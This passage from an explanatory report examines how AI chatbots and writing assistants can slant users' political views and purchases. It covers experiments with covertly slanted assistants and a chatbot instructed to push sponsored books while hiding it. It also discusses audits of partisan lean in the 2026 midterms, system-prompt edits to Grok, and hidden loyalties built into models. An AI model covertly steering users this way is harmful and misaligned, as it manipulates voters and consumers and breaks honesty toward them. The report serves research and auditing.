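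Most of the experiments also gave participants only one side, whereas in ordinary life they would hear from the opposing campaign, their families and the news. A chatbot that hasn't been told to persuade may also discuss both sides. In *DeliberationBench*, six models simply discussed policies with people, whose views changed modestly compared with those of participants in experiments on deliberate persuasion. Unlike the deliberative polls the study used as its standard, these conversations didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

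A better experiment would use a chatbot that people already rely on, in the months before a real vote. Researchers would randomly vary how it answers questions that users raise themselves, record how many users ever ask about the election, and follow users past election day. Public voting records in the United States show who voted but not whom they voted for, so researchers could assign each voting district a version of the chatbot and look for an effect in the official results.

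Such an experiment would have to be very large. The estimate for the hidden arguments in the eight-week experiment had a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of 1.36 percentage points with 2,566 people. For a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of *e* percentage points, the usual formula gives

people needed = 2,566 × (2.8 × 1.36 / *e*)²

Detecting an effect of 1 percentage point would take about 37,000 people. Detecting one of 0.15 points, roughly the lasting effect in the middle row of the table, would take about 1.7 million, and more if the experiment assigned whole districts instead of individuals. Only a large supplier has that many users. The supplier would also have to avoid deliberately tilting a real election, perhaps by giving a random group of districts a more neutral version of the chatbot than the one already in use.

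## Whether slanted help with writing, searching and shopping changes views and choices

Many people ask a chatbot to finish a paragraph, explain an unfamiliar subject or recommend something to buy, though few ask one to argue with them about politics. When researchers secretly slanted that help in experiments, it usually changed what people wrote, thought or chose, and many of them didn't notice. The largest effect was on a choice that probably mattered little to the people making it.

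### Writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest used an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. It was built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the assistant praise social media for one group and criticize it for the other. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word or ignore it.

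People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences. People who used the favorable assistant were about twice as likely to argue this, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. In a survey afterward, 45% of those who used the favorable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

Laziness explains only part of this. The slant was strongest in posts by people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still about half as strong among those who took four to six minutes. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves. The slant was also present from the first sentence, which would be surprising if the assistant's arguments had gradually convinced them. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly work out what they think from what they have just written.

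Among participants the assistant agreed with, only 10% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with. The effect on survey answers was about 0.2 standard deviations, much more than the 0.03 that Velez and colleagues found when a chatbot slipped arguments into everyday conversations. One likely reason is that everyone in the writing experiment had to spend several minutes on the subject of the slanted suggestions. The survey came right after the writing, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

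*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) tested more divisive subjects, including the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The study had 2,582 participants, according to the Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective*. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that about three-quarters of participants found the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". It also reports that participants' views moved toward the assistant's side even if they hadn't used its suggestions, so reading a suggestion may be enough to change someone's views.

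The researchers also warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterward, but neither made much difference. "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted," Naaman told Scientific American.

### Asking a slanted chatbot for information

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studied people who wanted information or advice. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 hidden liberal, conservative or neutral instructions and had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats use it for two tasks.

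In one task, participants learned about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. About four in five began with a plain question like "What is covenant marriage?". Democrats who used the conservative version became more favorable to conservative proposals than Democrats who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal version became less favorable. The neutral version also moved members of both parties toward the liberal side on proposals that liberals usually support, although it had no instructions to take a side.

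In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They showed the chatbot a draft budget, discussed it and then revised it. On average, Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. These budgets had no real consequences, so real officials might be harder to sway.

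The three versions used much the same persuasive techniques but stressed different considerations. The conservative version's answers focused more on safety and veterans' sacrifices, for example. Someone checking them for false statements could easily have missed the slant.

Of the participants given a slanted version, 54% recognized the bias, and their views and budgets shifted about as much as those of participants who did not. The experiment had so few participants, though, that it could have missed a moderate protective effect. Fisher and colleagues didn't test warnings. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people shifted less in some comparisons, which is weak evidence that general knowledge of AI helps.

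### The order of search results

People had the same worry about search engines long before ChatGPT. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants researched two or more candidates on a mock search engine that put pages favoring one candidate at the top of its results.

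Epstein and Robertson concluded that such rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. This figure is relative, so if 50 of 100 undecided people favored a candidate before searching, a 20% shift means 60 did afterward. Few participants noticed the bias, and in some versions of the experiment the researchers hid it further by putting one page favoring the other candidate near the top.

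Warnings worked better against biased search rankings than in the writing experiments. Epstein and Robertson, with David Lazer and Christo Wilson, repeated the test in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017) and found a shift of 39%. An alert about biased rankings cut it to 22%, and a more detailed alert cut it to 14%. Alternating between pages that favored each candidate removed the effect. People who saw an alert spent more time on lower-ranked pages. Chatbot users have no lower-ranked pages to turn to, which may be one reason warnings have helped them less.

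Critics mostly object to the claims Epstein later based on these results. In 2019 he told a US Senate subcommittee that Google had moved at least 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. He reached that estimate by applying effects measured in experiments to search results gathered from 95 people, and he didn't show that any voter had changed sides. Google denies reranking results to influence voters. *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2023) recorded real people's searches and found that the sites they chose to visit were more partisan than the ones Google showed them. Much of the slant in what committed partisans read probably comes from their own choices, but the finding is less reassuring about undecided voters, the group studied in the original experiments.

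### Recommendations that someone has paid for

A chatbot can put a sponsored product first, as a store's website can, but it can also change how it describes every product. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) found in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* that changing the descriptions could shift consumers' preferences without their noticing.

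*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared shopping with a search engine to shopping with a chatbot. In the study, 2,012 American e-book readers used one or the other to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495, and they expected to receive the book they chose. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. Software picked one in five books at random as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

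| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

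People named the books they thought were being promoted, and the detection score is the average share of those books that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Position alone made little difference, so nearly all of the effect came from what the chatbot said. It seldom invented facts. It praised the sponsored books, gave the others short, flat descriptions, and added caveats about them. Disparaging the alternatives was more closely linked to people's choices than praising the sponsored books, although Salvi and colleagues didn't assign these tactics at random. Requiring everything a chatbot says about a sponsored product to be true would therefore do little to stop this kind of steering.

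The warning and labels had no clear effect on choices, since the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could easily be chance. The chatbot persuaded fewer people when it had to be subtle, but it still did much better than neutral descriptions.

Participants could also swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real interest in the sponsored books. But most people in every group preferred the dollar, so they may not have cared much which book they got. People should be harder to steer when they care more about the choice, such as when choosing a mortgage or voting for a mayor.

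The experiment may understate the danger in one way, because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random. A real advertiser would pay to have a book recommended to people likely to enjoy it.

### Editing that changes a post's meaning

LinkedIn offered a button that rewrote users' posts for more than two years before withdrawing it in 2026. Someone using such a tool already has an opinion and only wants to express it better. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the rewritten text still expresses the same opinion. They gave nine models human-written posts and arguments on 13 disputed topics and asked for better versions. The models had standing instructions to keep "the user's voice and meaning". Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor).

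All nine models shifted the stance of the text they edited, usually in the same direction as one another. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 12B turned 61% of posts against feminism into posts that the software scored as in favor, and turned fewer than 1% of posts in favor into posts against. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the only closed model tested, the figures were 19% and 1%. Some of the errors look like missed sarcasm. For example, one post mocked fears about melting ice and used the hashtag "#climatechangehoax", but one model's edited version had "#ClimateAction".

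A user would probably reject an edit that switched their text to the other side of an issue, so Tsirtsis and colleagues left such edits out of their main results and measured only how far the other edits moved the text. Those edits still leaned one way on nearly every topic.

Gemma made posts more favorable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so the slant is not simply left or right. Part of the shift may come from a tendency to use upbeat language, which the scoring software could misclassify as support. But that can't easily explain why Gemma also turned 22% of arguments for the death penalty into arguments against it and almost never did the opposite. A model's stated opinions only moderately predicted how it edited posts. For example, the models expressed favorable views of atheism when asked but tended to make posts about it less favorable.

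These tests involved no human users, who might have corrected the edits. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) looked at how users respond. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT produced another version of each paragraph, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed the AI version only 23% of the time, and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time.

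A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had produced any of them. The AI versions made writers seem 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale and 4.5 points more extreme. Most writers said they didn't want to seem more extreme. Yet warning another group of writers about such distortions didn't make them more likely to edit the AI text or to prefer their own.

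Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't clearly help either. The researchers roughly halved the added extremeness by having the model write several versions and choosing the one they predicted would distort the writer's stance least. But the share of people who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%, so a supplier that wants satisfied users has little reason to make that change.

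### How a small shift could grow

An edited post may affect what its readers think and write next. Tsirtsis and colleagues built a mathematical model of this process by extending one that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990.

Opinions run from 0 to 1, and each person starts with an *innate opinion*. In every round, people read one another's posts and form a new opinion:

new opinion = λ × innate opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts they read

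λ is a person's *stubbornness*. Someone with λ = 1 never changes their opinion, while someone with λ = 0.2 gives 80% of the weight to other people's posts.

The AI editor changes each post before anyone reads it:

edited opinion = *m* × original opinion + (1 − *m*) × ν

Here ν is the editor's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and 1 − *m* is how strongly it pulls other opinions toward ν.

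Suppose λ = 0.2, *m* = 0.9 and ν = 0.7, and people's average opinion starts at 0.5. Editing the posts once moves their average by 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.5), or 0.02. People give some weight to their innate opinions, so after one round the average opinion has risen only to 0.516. But they now write their next posts from there, and the editor pushes those up too. The average reaches 0.528, then 0.536, and finally settles at about 0.557, where people's stubbornness balances the editor's pull. The total shift of 0.057 is nearly three times the one-off shift. The general formula is

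amplification = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

which in this case is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.9.

The formula applies only if everyone is equally stubborn, uses the editor for every post, and has as much total influence on others as others have on them. A celebrity with a million followers breaks the last condition. Even when all three conditions hold, the network amplifies the shift only if *m*(1 − λ) is greater than λ. With *m* = 0.9, stubbornness (λ) must be below about 0.47.

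| Stubbornness (λ) | Amplification | Final shift, if one edit shifts posts by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.095 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.057 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.038 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.018 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.005 |

Tsirtsis and colleagues dropped most of these conditions in simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users. They used Gemma's measured edits of posts about abortion and assumed that 60% of users let it edit everything. Across the mixes of stubbornness and starting opinion they tried, the final shift was at most 8.9 times the one-off shift. A high ratio can still mean a small final shift if the one-off shift is tiny.

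### Which assumptions matter most

Stubbornness (λ) matters most, and the evidence on persuasion suggests it is usually high in politics. With λ = 0.2, people would give other users' posts four times as much weight as their own starting views. Voters who barely changed their views after eight weeks of hidden arguments from a chatbot don't seem that easily influenced. Experiments support the Friedkin-Johnsen model in general, but they don't show that λ is low for abortion or gun control.

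Stubbornness may also change. In one variation, Tsirtsis and colleagues let people become less stubborn as the posts they read moved further from their innate opinions, and use AI less as their views became stronger. The average opinion still moved toward the AI's side. It moved less when people gave way more readily, and more when people with strong views used AI less. The simple formula would suggest the opposite in both cases, so it predicts poorly once people's behavior changes.

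Assuming constant use also tends to overstate the effect. If only one in ten people, spread evenly through the network, used the editor in the worked example, the final shift would be about 0.008 instead of 0.057. People can also lose access to the tool, as LinkedIn's users did.

There is better evidence for the assumption that readers trust edited posts, at least when they don't know about the editing. Röttger and colleagues gave readers 20 pence and let them send any part of it to a paragraph's author, who would receive three times as much and could return some. Readers sent about 1.6 pence more when AI had produced the paragraph. AI paragraphs also moved readers' views 1.4 points further than human ones. Readers might be warier of posts with an AI label.

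The same research casts doubt on another part of the formula, in which the editor pulls every opinion toward one point. That should bring people's posts closer together, but readers thought AI made writers on both sides sound more extreme. If AI pushes opponents apart by equal amounts, the average opinion may hardly move even as people argue more angrily. The simulations avoid some of this problem because they use the measured edits instead of a straight-line formula.

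In the model, an edited post changes only its readers' views, but Jakesch and colleagues found that slanted suggestions also changed the writers' views. Including that effect would make the shift larger.

The effect could also differ between communities. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions and found that a neutral AI model had more influence in groups of similar people than in mixed ones. But other AI models played all the people, so this is a hypothesis to test on humans.

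A platform could test for amplification by giving an editing tool to some randomly chosen communities and not to others. It would have to measure the opinions of people who never use the tool but read posts by people who do. A change in the edited posts wouldn't be evidence of amplification, since the tool changes them directly. If amplification happens, opinions should keep drifting in the editor's direction over several rounds of posting, and the average shift across the community should end up larger than the one-off shift in its posts. The network isn't amplifying the slant if nonusers' opinions don't change, or if they move once and then stop well short of the one-off shift.

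Withdrawing the tool would be a second test. In the mathematical model, people's innate opinions never change, so the average opinion should gradually return to where it started. LinkedIn's decision made such a test possible, but only the company knows which users relied on the button. X would be a better place to try it, because people argue about politics there much more. Tsirtsis and colleagues also traced a slant in how Grok explains posts on X to a single line of its instructions, so a platform can choose which way its tool pushes opinion as well as measure the effects.

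## Whether the chatbots in use take political sides, and whether audits can tell

Researchers in those experiments slanted the assistants on purpose, so the results show what a slant can do, but not whether the chatbots people use every day have one. Many voters assume those chatbots are neutral. The Philadelphia Inquirer found people treating chatbots as nonpartisan researchers and using them in place of news coverage and voter guides.

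Several teams audited popular models during the 2026 American midterm campaign. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the teams differed in what they asked and where they asked it. In one audit, an OpenAI model nearly always picked the Democrat, while in another, ChatGPT almost never recommended anyone.

### Short answers to divisive questions

In June, the Washington Post tested the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab markets to Christians and conservatives. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*. Gemini gave arguments from both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than the others but still made left-leaning arguments more often than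 right-leaning ones, and Arya frequently leaned left too. A supplier's politics therefore don't reliably predict how its model will answer.

The Post looked at short answers, which leave little room for a second side. A model that gives one argument in two sentences might give four in a full page. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, since Gemini usually fit both sides in.

In an earlier study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and collected 180,126 ratings of their slant, according to Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. They saw one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, the answers became more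 ambivalent and people rated them as more neutral.

Suppliers have since replaced most of the models in that study. But the study and the Post's test used quite different methods, and both found that most models lean left when they discuss issues, which makes the finding more credible than either test would alone. Neither measured whether the answers changed anyone's vote.

### When a model has to name a candidate

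On October 21, the research team Convovo used the API to ask OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. The team prompted the models to name one candidate and not to hedge. Both could search the web, and each answered three times per race.

In the headline result, GPT chose Democrats 97% of the time and Grok chose Republicans 92% of the time, excluding refusals and votes for minor candidates. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) went through the public data in *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Does AI lean toward a party too?") and gives the counts needed to recalculate the percentages with those responses included.

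| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 (75%) | 86 (6%) |
| Republican | 29 (2%) | 952 (66%) |
| Someone else | 13 (1%) | 24 (2%) |
| Refusal | 313 (22%) | 375 (26%) |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

The slant is still very large even counting refusals. GPT must have recommended Democrats in many districts where most voters choose Republicans, and Grok must have done the reverse.

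However, Convovo found that the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question, and OpenAI told TechCrunch that the API test didn't represent what ChatGPT users experience. The result matters more for developers who build on the API, because a company that used either model in a voter guide without adding instructions could end up recommending one party almost everywhere.

The answers also depended heavily on how the test was set up. In a second version, Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. In the original test, Grok refused only 375 times in total, so it could have refused all three times in at most 125 races. Since the second version changed two things at once, it doesn't show whether Grok refused more often because it had no web search or because it was given the party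 labels.

Web search may also have affected which candidates the models chose. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports that Grok often cited conservative sources, while GPT relied on Wikipedia and on publishers that have content deals with OpenAI. Although Convovo wrote no system prompt, every request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) that the researchers could neither read nor remove. Nobody outside Grok's developer can tell from this test whether that text had anything to do with politics.

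Critics have long objected to forcing models to pick multiple-choice answers. AI as Normal Technology's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* examined a claim of such bias in two early models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both gave direct opinions roughly 80% of the time when they had to pick an option, and much less often otherwise. The essay argues that these opinions matter little in practice because people don't use chatbots that way, and that the bias worth worrying about is a nudge during an open-ended conversation.

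Real voters also tend to say something about what they want, which can change the result. *LLMs as voting advice machines* tested how well 12 models, most of them now outdated, could match voters to parties, collecting 120 answers from each model. On average, the models recommended the Democrats in 25% of answers and the Republicans in 24%, and declined to recommend either in 51%. GPT-5.2 chose each party in 16.7% of its answers, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose the Democrats in 45% and the Republicans in 48%. The models usually declined to recommend a party unless the voter was a very good fit for one.

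The voter in Convovo's test stated no views, so the models had to base their choice on something else. The test is therefore good at revealing a model's default choice, but it is a poor guide to the advice a voter with a specific concern, such as hospital closures, would get.

The matching test results for Gemini 3 Flash show why audits need to report refusals. The model declined to choose 91.7% of the time, and the ten times it did choose, it recommended the Democrats. An audit that left out the refusals could report that it favored Democrats 100% of the time.

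### What people see in their own accounts

Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project came closest to measuring what voters see. Between October 31 and November 3, 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts. The questions covered where Senate candidates stood, how the administration's policies had worked out, what had happened at local campaign events, and whom to vote for based on the issue the user cared about most.

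Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored the answers on a seven-point scale, where −3 leaned furthest toward the Democrats and +3 furthest toward the Republicans. The researchers didn't tell these judges which answers had drawn on memory. AI judges may have a slant of their own, but it matters less here than in most audits. If a judge rates every answer half a point too far to the left, the difference between answers with memory on and off stays the same.

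With memory on, answers moved toward the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The change came mostly from what the answers emphasized, since the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone. The effect of memory was largest for answers about the news.

A small average change can hide some large ones. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. When a Republican in Ohio asked about the price of prescription drugs, the answer scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. Memory moved that answer toward the user's party but also made it more balanced.

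Only two of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice were outright recommendations, and both came with memory on. These results are preliminary, and people willing to install a researcher's browser extension may not be typical users. Even so, the results are better evidence about ChatGPT as voters use it than any test through the API.

Auditors who use a blank account can also miss slant that comes from memory. Suppose memory moves a chatbot's answers slightly to the left for every Democrat and slightly to the right for every Republican. The average slant across all users could then be zero, as could the slant in a new account, even though everyone with a history gets slanted answers.

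Chatbots can tailor their answers to a user without a long chat history. Fortune (2025) describes an MIT study that collected 16 million answers from 12 models during the 2024 campaign. Statements as short as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" changed the models' answers, some much more than others. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) says ChatGPT can also pick up a user's opinions from custom instructions, which are standing preferences the user writes. It warns that tailored answers can reinforce what people already think and narrow the range of views they see.

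### Who is behind the sources

A chatbot can describe both sides fairly and still rely on a source with a political purpose. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested this with sites that look like local newspapers but belong to political networks. It asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites.

Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of the partisan sites, and only one answer told the reader that a site was partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text. A voter in Alaska might read a summary based on The Alaska Independent or The Alaska Navigator without learning that American Independent Media runs the first and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, is behind the second.

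ChatGPT cited such sites in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8%) and Grok in 7 of 24 (29.2%), with the others in between. With only 24 answers per chatbot, the gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but the one between Claude (12 answers) and Gemini (10) could easily be chance. The questions involved sites that NewsGuard had already chosen, so the audit doesn't show how often chatbots cite such sites when asked ordinary election questions.

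Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The progressive networks published much more often during the period, which may explain the gap without any political preference in the chatbots. The result suggests that a political group can get into more answers by publishing more pages. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

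Chatbots also differ greatly in which pages they read. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, asked five models the same open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for the 18 days before the election, and recorded more than 15,750 answers. Two models answering the same question on the same day usually shared less than 10% of their sources.

About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own sites. Claude hardly ever cited either. More than half of its citations were to news stories, and it also used Wikipedia and polls. Claude looked up polls for 30% of its answers and the candidates' positions for 6%. None of this is partisan in itself, but someone who reads mainly about polls will learn more about who is winning than about what the candidates would do.

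Grok used the New York Times more than any other news outlet. This is surprising because, in Convovo's audit, Grok often cited conservative sources and nearly always picked Republicans. The wording of the question may explain much of the difference, because a model will search for different things when it has to justify a recommendation than when it has to describe a race. If so, the sources a chatbot uses for one kind of question are a poor guide to the sources it uses for another.

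### Four meanings of neutral

An auditor who wants to measure slant has to decide what an answer without slant would look like. Suppose a user asks about rent control, and a score of 0 means complete opposition while 100 means complete support. The slant is then

slant = position of the answer − neutral position

Suppose the chatbot gives each side half the space, which puts its answer at 50, while the city's median voter is at 60 and housing economists average 20. These numbers are invented, but such gaps between voters and experts are common.

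| Meaning of neutral | Neutral position | Slant of the same answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space for both sides | 50 | 0 | Makes a weak argument look as good as a strong one |
| The median voter's view | 60 | 10 points against rent control | Changes from place to place, and the majority can be wrong about facts |
| Expert consensus | 20 | 30 points in favor | Experts can't settle how much fairness to tenants is worth |
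| User approval | Wherever users see no slant | Depends on who does the rating | People may mistake agreement for fairness |

The chatbot's answers are the same in every row, and only the standard for judging them changes. Judged by whether they gave each side equal space, Gemini did very well in the Post's test and OpenAI's model did badly. Judged by expert consensus, a one-sided answer can be better when the evidence is one-sided, as it is on whether vaccines cause autism. Many political questions mix facts with values, so an auditor might use expert consensus for what rent control does to the supply of housing and equal space for whether its benefits justify that effect.

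Westwood and colleagues used user approval as their measure. This avoids asking a researcher to decide what is fair, and it has some commercial appeal, since Republicans in the study became modestly more interested in using models instructed to be neutral. But it works badly when a chatbot remembers its users. A chatbot that leaned slightly toward each user's own party might get higher ratings from everyone, while an auditor who checked whether each side got equal space would find more slant than before.

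One argument for refusing to answer is that a refusal favors nobody directly, but it doesn't help a voter who faces a ballot with 30 unfamiliar names. Refusals can also be slanted if a chatbot refuses questions about one party's candidates more often than questions about the other's. Audits that count refusals as neutral will miss this unless they compare the refusal rates for the two parties.

### The suppliers' own scores

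The companies describe their goals slightly differently. Digital Trends reports that, in response to the Post's test, Google said Gemini is built not to favor any ideology, Anthropic said Claude is trained to treat political viewpoints equally, and OpenAI said ChatGPT is objective by default. Objectivity and equal treatment are different standards, and a chatbot can't always meet both on a question where the evidence favors one side.

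Anthropic announced in October that its Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 models scored 99% on its own test of political even-handedness. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) found no mention of the number of questions, the identity of the grader or the margin of error in the company's published material on that test. Without those details, outsiders can't repeat the test or tell how much a score of 99% means.

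The Stochastic Parrot, a website run largely by software, then did a small test of its own. It gave two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and two models from other companies 36 pairs of mirror-image requests. For example, one request might ask for the case for stricter gun laws and the other for the case against. A fair model should put the same effort into both. A judge model from outside Anthropic rated the Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. Repeat tests gave stronger evidence of lopsided answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than from Claude, though the site retested only one Claude pair.

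These results fit Anthropic's figure but can't confirm it. With only 36 pairs, a perfect score is consistent with a true rate as low as about 90%, and a score of 34 with a true rate of about 82% to 98%.

Mirror-image requests also measure only one kind of fairness. A model could write equally good essays for and against stricter gun laws but still bring up mostly one side's arguments when somebody asks an open question about them. It would do well on the paired test and badly on one like the Post's. The paired test matters more for a debating student who asks for a particular essay, while a test like the Post's matters more for someone who hasn't made up their mind.

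### What the audits don't reach

Testing through the API is cheap, but suppliers can reply that the product behaves differently. Sometimes the difference is small. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports on a test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which about a third of Claude's October answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated. Anthropic said that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the API, but the nonprofit said it had gotten comparable results from Claude's website. The test measured accuracy, not slant, but auditors of slant could answer the same objection by repeating a sample of their questions in the app.

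The audits also concentrated on prominent races. Convovo asked about Congress and governors, and both the Princeton project and Miyazaki and Thompson asked about Senate candidates. Most voters already know which party they prefer in these races. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters have less other information about these contests, and many ballots show no party label for them. Researchers would probably learn more about chatbots' influence by auditing their advice on judges and ballot measures than by auditing Senate races again.

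The timing of audits is another weakness. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting in a week it studied before the midterms. On Election Day the share was above 5%. So chatbots have the most political influence in the last few days, but Convovo's main test was on one day almost two weeks earlier. After a test, a supplier can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and the news that a chatbot finds through web search changes daily.

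Repeated tests can catch changes in a model's answers as they happen. The MIT researchers questioned their 12 models almost every day from July through November 2024. During the campaign, the models came to associate Kamala Harris more with "compassionate" and Donald Trump more with "trustworthy". Fortune notes that the researchers did not claim to know why. A record of when the answers changed at least gives journalists a date to ask the supplier about.

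A slant aimed at a few people is much harder to find. Suppose a supplier slanted the answers of 1 in every 100 users. If an auditor recruited 160 users at random, as many as in the Princeton audit, the chance of including at least one affected person would be

1 − 0.99^160 ≈ 0.80

If a supplier slants a chatbot's answers for only 1% of users, an auditor who recruits 100 to 200 people should expect only one or two affected users, and their answers would be lost in the ordinary variation between accounts. To study 50 affected users, the auditor would need to recruit about 5,000 people. If the supplier targeted only undecided voters in one state, a national sample might contain none of them. Auditors who know which group to suspect can recruit from it directly, so a leaked instruction or a tip from an employee could help more than thousands of extra test questions.

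Deliberate slant can also be built into the model itself. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider a general political bias the least worrying form of tampering, because standard tests can detect it fairly easily. They worry more about models with hidden loyalties. Tests that look only at answers can't rule out behavior that appears only in situations the testers never create. Banerjee and Aarne recommend four defenses: guarding the computers used for training and keeping tamper-proof logs of who changes what, checking where the training data came from, examining the weights as well as the answers, and monitoring models after release. All four are still underdeveloped, and they doubt that companies will pay for enough of this work without government help.

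## Cases in which owners or governments changed what a model says

An audit can show that a model's answers favor one side, but it seldom shows why. In a few cases outsiders know the cause because a supplier admitted a change or left the model's instructions where users could read them. Most of these cases involve Grok, and most of the changes were to its system prompt.

### Grok in 2025

In February 2025, users of X noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the change. According to Fortune (2025), he said that a former OpenAI employee had made it without asking anyone, that Musk had no part in it, and that xAI removed the line once people pointed it out. The instruction only kept one kind of source out of Grok's answers and didn't make it praise anyone.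 If xAI had hidden the prompt, users would have had little to notice except the absence of Musk's and Trump's names.

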